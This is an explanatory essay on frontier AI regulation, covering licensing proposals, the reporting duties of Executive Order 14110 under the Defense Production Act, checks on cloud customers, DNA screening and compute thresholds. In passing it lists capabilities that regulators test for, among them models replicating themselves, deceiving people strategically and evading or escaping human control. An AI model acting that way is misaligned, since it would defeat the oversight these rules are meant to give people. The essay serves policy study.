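Evaluation mandates and incident reporting were the clearest cases of drafting in advance, since both appeared in a complete legal text 19 months before ChatGPT's release. But that text applied the duties to particular uses of AI, so extending them to frontier models still required substantial new drafting. Tutt proposed licensing about five years before that text but did not write a bill. The Center for AI Policy published its model bill in April 2024, well after lawmakers had started paying attention.

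The compute threshold was the newest of the four. Scherer had mentioned computing power once, as a feature that might make a system ineligible for testing under lighter liability rules, not as a measure of the operations used in training. In his first idea, Muehlhauser suggested a threshold of "as much compute as $1 billion can buy today". A drafter would have had to convert that into a number of operations. If an Nvidia A100 chip cost $1.50 an hour to rent and ran at 40% of its peak speed, $1 billion would have bought about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or half that at twice the rental price.

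Academic lawyers had not done much to fill these gaps. Scherer complained in 2016 that there was little scholarship on how to regulate AI. Arbel, Tokson and Lin made a similar complaint in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and wrote that computer scientists and technologists had dominated the discussion.

A proposal can be older than its publication date. The experts Muehlhauser mentioned may have started their drafts before ChatGPT appeared, but lawmakers could not have used drafts that were still private.

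## Licensing proposals from 2023 onward

No bill had been based on Tutt's 2016 licensing proposal when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, recommended a similar approach in testimony to the US Senate.

### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Senator Richard Blumenthal that there be licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above some capability threshold (official transcript, Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific rules, Altman proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences, tests for dangerous capabilities such as a model's ability to copy itself onto outside computers, and independent audits. Senator Lindsey Graham pointed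 out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and Altman agreed that AI tools should need one too.

Altman was vaguer about which models he meant. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to define them would be by training compute, but that a list of capabilities would be more accurate. Ossoff asked for the list. Altman offered to send it later and then, when pressed, suggested models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for much more powerful future models, not for what models could do at the time.

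Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur, wanted a review like the FDA's. Before releasing a model widely, a developer would have to show evidence that its benefits outweighed its harms, and outside scientists would examine this safety case. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI. She told Graham she did not think a new agency was necessary, and conceded only that some tools might need a licence.

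Several senators had doubts as well. Hirono could not picture a scheme that would cover such a broad technology. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that industries usually capture the agencies that regulate them, and suggested letting injured people sue instead.

Licensing therefore had a famous supporter in May 2023, but the proposal contained very little detail. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar call soon afterwards, according to the Brookings commentary *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. The commentary described licensing as inadequate by itself, especially if it covered only the most capable models.

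### How far *Frontier AI Regulation* went

The most detailed treatment that summer was *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a July paper whose 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and some means of making developers comply. Licensing was only one option for ensuring compliance, alongside voluntary certification and a regulator that could punish violations after the fact.

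They did endorse government intervention, because they thought self-regulation would probably not be enough, but they were much more guarded about licensing. They wrote that it was "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They thought licensing the systems of mid-2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk. If models became dangerous enough, they thought, requiring a licence for wide release might be justified, and perhaps for development too.

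The paper called on governments to immediately support work on standards and consider collecting more information from developers. It warned that regulating too early could lock in bad requirements. According to a note on the first page, being listed as an author did not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by the author's employer, so the paper did not commit OpenAI or Google DeepMind to anything.

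Anderljung and colleagues also admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulation, and they offered 10^26 FLOP only as an example of a compute threshold. The paper was a cautious policy memo. Congressional staff could have taken reasons, precedents and a list of open questions from it, but no statutory language.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal framework

On 8 September 2023, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal announced a short framework for a US AI law, published by Blumenthal's office. Its first item would require companies to get a license from an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition.

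Senators Blumenthal and Hawley gave GPT-4 as an example of a general-purpose model that their licensing proposal would cover. Altman had told the Senate that licensing was not for models like GPT-4, and Anderljung and colleagues had thought it excessive for present systems. Within four months, the proposal had moved from future models to one already on sale, although nobody had worked out what a licensed company would have to prove.

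A company would register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. The senators also included Hawley's preferred remedy, a right for injured people to sue.

They did not explain what made a model sophisticated, what test results were good enough, whether the body could refuse a company that had all four programmes in place, or how a company would lose its licence. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted that the government would have to define key elements before it could license firms appropriately.

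Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Kramer Levin's *US Senate Holds Hearing on Bipartisan AI Framework* reports that witnesses from Microsoft, Nvidia and Boston University called the framework a good start at a hearing that month. The two senators did not introduce a licensing bill that year.

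### From application to withdrawal

None of these proposals sets out a complete procedure, but one can be assembled from their parts. Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the law sets its threshold at 10^26.

The company knows before training starts that it needs a licence, because developers plan their training compute carefully. This is the main attraction of a compute threshold over a list of capabilities, which nobody can confirm until the model exists. Altman wanted the company to apply to a new agency, while the senators wanted it to apply to the oversight body they had proposed. Anderljung and colleagues took no position on which agency should issue licences.

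The company might first need a development licence. To get one, it would show that it could protect the model from theft, had assessed the risks of the training run, and kept a register of safety incidents. Anderljung and colleagues reasoned that licensing should start this early because thieves can steal a model before its release, and because a company can use a powerful model internally without releasing it. They found precedents in the special certificates that experimental aircraft need in the United States, and in the registration and inspection of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

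During and after training, the company would test for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its developer or user intends. Outside experts would also run their own tests. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, by the Center for AI Policy, whose own model bill came later, lists the evidence the group wanted a licensing body to see. The list includes how well a model can write malware, design bioweapons, replicate autonomously and deceive people strategically, as well as the developer's measures against unauthorised access.

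The agency would then decide on release. Anderljung and colleagues sketched four possible outcomes:

- If the model is extremely unlikely to pose severe risks, the company can release it without additional restrictions.
- If the tests find no severe risk but leave notable uncertainty, the company releases it under close monitoring, for perhaps 12 months.
- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the company adds safeguards, such as identity checks on customers or a ban on certain applications.
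- If the model poses severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably reduce, the company does not release it, and considers deleting it.

Their example of the last case was an assistant that could design a pathogen capable of causing a COVID-scale pandemic and order its manufacture without human help.

After release, the company would run a lighter version of the assessment again, perhaps every three months, because users keep finding new ways to get more out of a model. The company would keep its licence only while it met the standards.

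Altman and Graham both wanted the agency to be able to withdraw a licence, but neither described how. Under existing US administrative law, an agency normally has to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to fix the problem before it starts proceedings to revoke the licence, except where the violation is wilful or public safety requires faster action. Developers could still go to court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of the litigation risks, concludes that the government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, since due process protects that interest.

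Withdrawing a licence is useful only if the model can still be switched off, which is possible when customers reach it through the company's servers. If the company has published the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone may have a copy, and revoking the licence does not retrieve those copies.

### Whether licensing could work

Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, examined licensing as one of four proposals they considered dominant in the United States. Their summary, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Stanford HAI, November 2023), warns that each could miss the harm it was aimed at or conflict with other goals. The full article, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), assesses whether the technical methods each proposal needs exist and whether an institution could carry it out.

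| Proposal | Technical problem | Institutional problem | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Some of the information may be impossible to collect | Officials need expertise to identify and check what matters | Disproportionate burdens, or disclosures that defeat their purpose |
| Registration | Criteria may not match risk | Large volume, evasion, coordination between agencies | Less independent evaluation |
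| Licensing | Standards that ignore a model's application are hard to define | Supervision and enforcement | Protection of established companies |
| Auditing | Uniform, workable criteria are hard to find | Auditors have to stay independent | High cost |

Licensing is not obviously worse than the other proposals on this list, but mistakes in its design would probably do more harm. A badly designed licence stops lawful work or gives official approval to a dangerous model, which is more serious than the time wasted by a bad disclosure form.

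The missing safety standard is the hardest of these problems because, as with Tutt's approval standards, a general-purpose model has no single use to test. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell studied what they call approval regulation, in which permission depends at least partly on experiments that meet a minimum standard. They thought a simple copy of it would fit frontier AI badly, partly because the regulated product is hard to define and partly because the harms are too uncertain to be assigned probabilities. Anderljung and colleagues, who were more sympathetic to licensing, also acknowledged that no robust set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities existed yet. *Rules for Robots*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, listed licensing among the early proposals in a warning about "Ready! Fire! Aim!" regulation.

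The best reply is that an agency could start with licence requirements it knows how to check, such as security against theft, and add test standards as the science improves. Marcus's safety case also puts the burden on the developer to explain why its evidence is sufficient. This reply seems strong for a development licence but weaker for a release licence, which would certify only that the company had completed the paperwork if the agency had no basis for refusing a model.

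Guha and colleagues also question whether models add to the danger. They compare fears about AI and bioweapons with the alarm over synthetic biology in 2010, which proved exaggerated, at least for the time being. They found that Wikipedia offered pointers similar to those that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had obtained from chatbots in an exercise about pandemics. Anderljung and colleagues had already accepted that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk compared with what people could do without it. The Wikipedia comparison, however, is a poor guide to the far more capable models of 2026.

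In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (June 2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected to licensing mainly because it would be hard to enforce. They argued that malicious developers would not apply for licences, and that finding them would require surveillance of data centres and extraordinary international cooperation. Their example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open-weight language models (those whose weights anyone can download). Its developers trained it on 384 Nvidia A100 chips in 60 days, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million.

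The Falcon example is less damaging to the case for licensing than it looks, because a law with the 10^26 FLOP threshold that Anderljung and colleagues floated would not have covered the model. Falcon's training run took about 553,000 chip-hours. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, it used roughly 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/400 of the threshold. Kapoor and Narayanan anticipated this answer and replied that a threshold would help for a few years at most, because the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling. In image recognition, it fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. At that pace, a capability that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million after about eight and a half years, and costs for language models have probably fallen faster.

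Licensing probably only delays the spread of a capability, and the value of that delay depends on what governments do with it. Anderljung and colleagues wanted companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and a few extra years could be valuable if such defences were in place by then. Open weights can shorten the delay considerably. Meta limited access to its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and users had posted the weights publicly within a week. Another developer can also take a published model that falls below the licensing threshold and train it further. Anderljung and colleagues suggested minimal conditions for publishing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount, which would extend the law to many more developers.

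Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that licences would concentrate the industry. If thousands of products depend on one model, they share its security flaws, and a job applicant rejected by one employer's software may be rejected everywhere. This objection is in some tension with the one about enforcement, since a rule that everyone can evade does little to limit competition. They can both hold if the rule burdens honest newcomers while malicious developers ignore it.

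Altman answered in the Senate that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading developers, with lighter rules for start-ups, researchers and open-source projects. The proposed threshold would largely achieve this by itself, because a run of 10^26 FLOP cost around $100 million or more in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested subsidies for smaller applicants. These measures protect small companies that intend to stay small, but do less for a challenger trying to reach the frontier, which is the competition an established developer has most reason to fear. Altman even saw some advantage in having few leading developers, since a regulator would have fewer to watch.

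Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies and companies would still "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. Another exchange at the hearing showed how difficult staffing would be. When Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. An agency that depended on its licence holders to suggest staff would be prone to regulatory capture from the start.

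Supporters can reply that outside auditors could do much of the testing and that conflict-of-interest rules would help. Guha and colleagues preferred to build the government's knowledge first through reports of harmful incidents and third-party audits under government oversight, because neither would require a drastic increase in its capacity. That order is sensible if there is time. An agency that starts recruiting only after models become dangerous may need years to become competent, so concern about capacity is also a reason to create the agency before giving it the power to refuse a licence.

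### What governments adopted

The United States adopted no licence for AI models in 2023. President Biden's executive order that October required certain developers to submit reports, but not to wait for permission. In the Senate, Graham and Elizabeth Warren proposed a commission that would license dominant technology platforms, and Todd Young and Maria Cantwell planned a licensing regime for releasing advanced models, according to IAPP's *US senators to introduce legislation creating licensing regime for advanced AI systems*. The AI bill that Young and Cantwell introduced in April 2024 relied on voluntary standards instead.

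China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023, before Hawley and Blumenthal published their framework. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Officials have applied this requirement to chatbots generally. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August, after receiving approval.

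A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the assessment. The provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Much of the forbidden content is political, beginning with anything that undermines the socialist system.

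The Chinese rule is best understood as a release licence for public services. The Chinese term means a filing for the record, and Article 23 of the measures treats licences as something separate, which a provider must obtain if another law requires one. In practice, though, a company cannot lawfully open a covered service to the public until the regulator accepts its filing, and the regulator can refuse, which makes the filing a licence in the sense used here. An employee of a company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first review, for unclear reasons, and passed the second after months of work. The rule does not cover training, internal use or, for the most part, the publication of weights.

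China's experience also provides some evidence on the objections. Its internet regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, so an agency can process many applications, and the requirement did not reserve the market for a handful of companies. But the Chinese authorities could set a pass mark because they were mainly testing what a model would say. Their experience offers little help with testing whether a model could assist in building a weapon or escape human control.

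### Powers to block a model in late 2026

By December 2026, Congress had still not passed a licensing law, and the White House had ruled out creating a licence by executive action. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to share frontier models with federal evaluators. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the order expressly forbids interpreting it as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance. President Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

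Hawley and Blumenthal had already moved away from their 2023 design. Under the bill they introduced in September 2025, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to take part in a federal evaluation programme. Developers that deployed a model without taking part would be fined $1 million a day, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). This would keep a model off the market if its developer refused to cooperate. The requirement differs from a licence because developers only have to participate. The bill sets no score that a model has to reach, so a developer could meet the condition for release even if the results were alarming.

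Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a provider can put a general-purpose model on the market without the European Commission's permission. From August 2026, the Commission can order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Legislators can also tie a stop order to a covered incident, an event that the law defines as triggering emergency powers. Several doubts about licensing matter less here, because officials only have to decide whether the event has happened and whether the model is still dangerous. They do not have to review every model or settle on a general standard of safety.

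When an agency is slow, understaffed or unsure, a licensing law keeps the model off the market at the developer's expense, whereas a recall power or stop order leaves it in use and the public exposed to the risk. To use either power, the agency also has to find the evidence itself, often from a company that knows much more about the model. And if the developer has already published the weights, an order to withdraw the model comes too late to remove the copies others have downloaded.

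## Reporting duties in the October 2023 executive order

The main US measure on frontier models in 2023 was a reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October. Most of the order directed federal agencies to write guidelines, carry out studies or manage their own use of AI, but Section 4.2 placed duties on private companies developing the most capable models.

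### What companies had to report

The order applied these duties to "dual-use foundation models". To meet the definition, a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful in many contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

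Under section 4.2 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring four kinds of information:

- **Training runs.** Companies had to report current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers.
- **Model weights.** They had to report who owned and held the weights, and what physical and digital security protected them.
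- **Red-team tests.** In these tests, people deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour in a model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on them. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.
- **Large computing clusters.** Owners had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

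The first three duties applied to companies developing such a model or "demonstrating an intent to develop" one. The fourth also applied to individuals and other organisations, whatever they used the cluster for.

Because nobody can confirm such abilities before training, the order set interim numerical tests, which the department could change. They covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. They also covered any cluster that stood in a single data centre, had fast internal connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. In 2023, reaching that speed took about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, counting 16-bit operations. Such a cluster would need about 12 days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations, or 29 days at 40% of full speed, so the test covered sites that could train a covered model in roughly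 a month.

Section 4.2 required a company to report if it found that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, but the company could still release the model immediately. The section also did not clearly require companies to run any tests.

### The power to demand information

A president can impose duties on private companies by executive order only if the Constitution or a law grants the power to do so. Congress had passed no law on frontier models and was not close to passing one. In June 2024, the Center for American Progress' *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* judged that new legislation did not appear imminent. Senate leader Chuck Schumer's series of private forums on AI in 2023 had led to a white paper.

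The White House used the Defense Production Act of 1950. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the act, and expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Presidents had already delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) surveys industries that matter to the military.

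This let BIS start quickly. It sent a mandatory survey to AI companies on 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order. By comparison, Congress took fifteen months after the SolarWinds breach to pass its cyber-incident law.

Relying on a defence law also affected how officials justified the reports. When BIS later proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024), it began with the military's need for good AI. Makers of aircraft, tanks and surveillance equipment were adopting the technology, so the government needed to know which companies were building advanced models and whether it should "stimulate development" of more. BIS mentioned the danger that terrorists or foreign states might misuse the models only at the end of its argument. The order's stated concern was safe and reliable AI, and under a law written for that purpose, BIS would not have needed to argue from military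 need first.

### Where the idea came from

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI (Bullock, Van Arsdale et al., 2024), is the fullest legal analysis of this route. The published version, which discusses the order throughout, is dated July 2024, nine months after Biden signed, and so came too late to influence the order. The memo ranks the Defense Production Act first among the powers it surveys, ahead of export controls, emergency economic powers and conditions on federal funding, but concludes that existing law could not support a complete system for tracking and licensing frontier models. It is still useful preparation for a later administration.

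The legal idea predated the order. In April 2021, *A DPA for the 21st Century* argued that existing laws already gave officials tools to regulate AI development that affects national security (Baker (2021)). CSET, which published the brief, said the Defense Production Act's application to AI "can be substantial". That July, the Center for a New American Security recommended more use of industry surveys to track research, manufacturing capacity and supply-chain risks (CNAS (2021)).

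The closest match came from Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND and a former White House official. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 April 2023, Matheny (2023) recommended using the act to make companies report large clusters, training runs and trained models. He suggested thresholds of 1,000 AI chips for clusters, 10^27 "bit operations" for training runs and 100 billion parameters for models. If a 16-bit calculation counts as 16 bit operations, as it did in US export controls on chips, his training threshold equals about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations, fairly close to the order's 10^26. His cluster threshold was far stricter, since 1,000 H100 chips supply only about a hundredth of the computing power at which the order required reporting.

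Matheny's proposal was one clause in a list. It named an idea and gave a legal basis and some numbers. RAND then helped turn ideas like this into text. Senator Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny that September demanding details. His letter cites a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. RAND's spokesperson had described its contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

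Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), testimony by another RAND official. That overlap is limited evidence of influence, because Alstott testified on 19 September, six weeks before Biden signed the order. Drafting was probably well under way by then, so the testimony may reflect what RAND and the White House were already discussing. Cruz's letter is also partisan, and much of it accuses RAND of helping to censor Americans. But RAND acknowledged helping with the order, and Matheny's testimony came more than six months before it was signed. Together, these facts make a good case that people outside government prepared part of the text. Those people also had the contacts in government that gabsherm thinks most AI safety advocates lack.

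### The survey and the proposed rule

Very little is public about what companies reported. BIS says it collected information through the January survey, but the law makes the answers confidential, and BIS did not publish the questions or name the companies. Bullock and colleagues had found no further official details by the summer of 2024.

BIS proposed a permanent reporting system on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after the order. A company would email BIS every quarter if it planned, within the next six months, to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquire a large enough computing cluster. BIS would then send questions on the subjects in the order, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. After reporting a covered activity, a company with nothing new to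 report would have to confirm this every quarter for seven more quarters before it could stop emailing BIS.

BIS's proposal made the order's duties more precise. It replaced "an intent to develop" with a plan for the next six months, which is easier to identify. It also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations; otherwise, two counts of the same model's training compute could have differed by a factor of two. And it dropped the condition that a cluster be in a single data centre. That condition would have let a company connect two sites, each below the threshold, and report neither.

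BIS estimated that complying with the rule would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. It thought that between zero and 15 companies, all of them large technology firms, then exceeded the thresholds. With 15 companies, that would be about 330 hours each, a trivial cost compared with a $100 million training run. The low end of the range meant BIS was not certain the rule would apply to anyone at first, though it expected the number to grow as the technology advanced.

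President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, before BIS had issued a final rule.

The quarterly system therefore never operated, and the survey was run only once, with results that outsiders cannot assess. The duty to report clusters was probably the easiest to enforce, because a site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide and officials could check a report against chip sales or electricity supply. Advance notice of training runs also seems practical, since companies plan runs of that size well ahead, but officials would have had trouble proving that a company had concealed a plan.

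The order required companies to describe how they secured model weights, but it set no security standard. A company could have complied fully by truthfully reporting that its protection was poor. BIS would have needed staff who could judge the reports and a separate power to make companies improve.

The red-team results were the most valuable information on the list and the hardest to use. Companies designed their own tests, so one company's reassuring result might only mean that its test was easier than a competitor's. A reporting duty may discourage a company from looking for problems if it must report any it finds but is not required to look. But a company that expects to show its results to the government also has a reason to fix problems first. The survey's confidential answers might show which effect was stronger, though one round would be weak evidence either way.

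### The dispute over Congress's role

Republicans began objecting within weeks. In December 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Defense Production Act inconsistent. She complained that he had invoked it against AI developers but not to speed up environmental permits for chip factories, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023).

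The main public confrontation was a House hearing on 21 March 2024, recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Nancy Mace, who chaired it, called this use of the act "quite frankly, illegal". She cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general, who argued that the act lets the government promote production but not serve as a gatekeeper for new technology. She added that wartime powers should be temporary, whereas AI was not going away. Chilson (2024), a witness from the Abundance Institute, accepted that the president could order agencies to gather information and manage their own use of AI, but objected to section 4.2 because it imposed new obligations on private companies.

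The argument about production is not very convincing against section 705, which is a power to collect information. The order did not stop anyone from building or releasing a model, so "gatekeeper" overstates what it did. Bullock and colleagues call the main public arguments against its legality "legally dubious". They take more seriously the concern that the order required reports indefinitely, whereas earlier surveys had captured an industry at one moment. BIS had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. They also note that President George H. W. Bush, when he signed a renewal of the act in 1992, objected to using section 705 in peacetime to collect data from American companies. His remark is not binding, but it shows that unease about the power was not confined to opponents of AI regulation. Nobody had sued by the time they wrote, and after the revocation no court had to decide whether the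 order was legal.

A more practical objection was that the reports could be stolen. In an exchange that the R Street Institute published, Mace pointed out that hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email account the year before. She also quoted John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who warned that the reports would give foreign spies a "target list". Mace exaggerated how much companies would hand over. She spoke of daily reports, but BIS later proposed quarterly ones, and the order did not ask for model weights. Even so, a file listing the locations of the largest clusters and the defences around the best models would be well worth stealing. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to store it.

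Other critics thought the White House had made a decision that belonged to Congress. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the hearing that the order raised concerns about the separation of powers while Congress was still debating its approach. According to The Washington Times (2024), Biden's allies applauded him for writing rules while lawmakers failed to act. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, quoted witnesses Republicans had invited to an earlier hearing, who had called the order a big first step. One of them had added that "Congress must now kick in".

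The criticism is only partly right about legitimacy. Congress had granted the power in section 705 and could take it back. The act was due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it, so lawmakers would soon have had a chance to object.

The argument is much stronger when applied to how long the policy would last. Biden did not need any Republican votes for his order, so no Republican had a stake in keeping it, and the party's 2024 platform promised to repeal it. In an April 2024 paper quoted in Cruz's letter, RAND warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent.

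Acting without Congress may also have made a law less likely. Reporting had some Republican support in 2023, since it was part of the framework that Josh Hawley wrote with Richard Blumenthal, but the order gave other Republicans a reason to treat the idea as Biden's. However, Congress had no bill near passage that the order could have displaced, and Republicans did not oppose everything in the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in Trump's order of June 2026 resemble those in Biden's, although Trump's scheme for developers is voluntary. In 2023 the realistic choice was probably between a reporting duty that the next president could cancel and no federal duty at all. Accepting a duty that could be cancelled was reasonable, provided that its supporters spent the following year looking for votes in both parties.

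### Checking who rents computing power

The order was also meant to identify foreigners who were using American cloud companies to train large models. A developer that cannot buy advanced chips because of US export controls may still be able to rent time on them over the internet.

The idea of identity checks came from an earlier concern that hackers could hide behind rented American servers. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The department had still not finished the rules when Biden's order extended the project to AI. In April 2023, Matheny had suggested writing customer checks into the Defense Department's contracts with cloud companies instead.

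Biden's version would require cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could be useful for malicious cyber activity. Until the department set its own definition, this meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the order's threshold. Cloud companies would also have to ensure that foreign resellers of their services checked customers' identities and kept records such as names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses.

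The legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate transactions involving foreigners during a declared emergency. The emergency, declared in 2015, concerned cyberattacks from abroad. Biden told Congress in *House Document 118-75* that the threat was continuing. Bullock and colleagues found this part of the order much less controversial than the reports required from developers. It placed no duty on American developers as such, and it built on a Republican president's policy.

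The department proposed a rule on 29 January 2024 but had not completed it when Trump revoked the order. His own 2021 order, which provided the legal basis for the basic identity checks, remained in force, but the revocation removed the instruction to require reports on AI training.

Banks already check customers' identities, and cloud companies could presumably learn to, although a determined customer can use a front company. Recognising a reportable training run would have been harder. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but it may not know what the customer is computing. The interim definition also required a single large cluster, so a customer could have avoided it by splitting the work between sites or providers. No cloud company ever had to apply these rules, so nobody knows how often these problems would have arisen.

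### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order could unknowingly supply someone who is building a pathogen. They can reduce the risk by comparing each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. The US health department published voluntary guidance on this screening in October 2010, thirteen years before Biden's order, making it the oldest of the ideas discussed here. Screening also does not depend on knowing which AI model, if any, helped the customer.

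Section 4.4(b) gave the White House science office 180 days to write a framework for screening DNA purchases. It required agencies that fund life-science research to make their grant recipients buy only from suppliers that followed the framework, but the order did not require DNA companies themselves to screen. NIST would work with the industry on technical standards, and the Department of Homeland Security would develop ways to test whether the screening could be fooled.

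Attaching the condition to federal funding avoided the argument about the Defense Production Act, but it left a gap. A supplier that sold only to privately funded customers could ignore the framework, and terrorist groups are unlikely to buy with federal research grants. The condition would still have put commercial pressure on suppliers, since few would want to lose every federally funded laboratory as a customer. Bullock and colleagues mention a law journal article whose proposal could have closed the gap. The article argued that the health department could already require screening under a 2002 law on dangerous pathogens, although the department seemed to read its powers more narrowly.

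The science office published its framework on schedule in April 2024, and the purchasing condition was due to apply from the spring of 2025. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still called for every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen both their orders and their customers.

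## Compute thresholds from 2023 to 2026

Biden's officials used training compute to decide which AI companies had to report to the government. EU negotiators chose the same measure a few weeks later. Researchers have criticised the choice ever since, but drafters have mostly kept it and added other tests.

### How to count training compute

For a standard language model, one line of arithmetic gives a good estimate:

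*C* ≈ 6*ND*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes in training. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released with open weights in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

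6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but less than half the American order's 10^26.

Officials can also estimate the total operations in a training run by multiplying the cluster's speed by the length of the run. At the order's cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second, 10^26 operations take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. People often confuse the total with the rate. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* described the order's threshold for models as 10^26 operations per second, a million times the order's threshold for clusters.

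Much of the appeal of compute thresholds to drafters is practical, as Heim explains in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024). A company knows how much compute a large training run will use before it begins, so it can secure the model from the start. A cloud provider can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design.

Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold spares most small developers. Heim estimated that the final training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, assuming that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour. These figures exclude staff and earlier experiments, and they imply that the chips run at about 70% of their peak speed. At 40%, the larger run would cost about $126 million.

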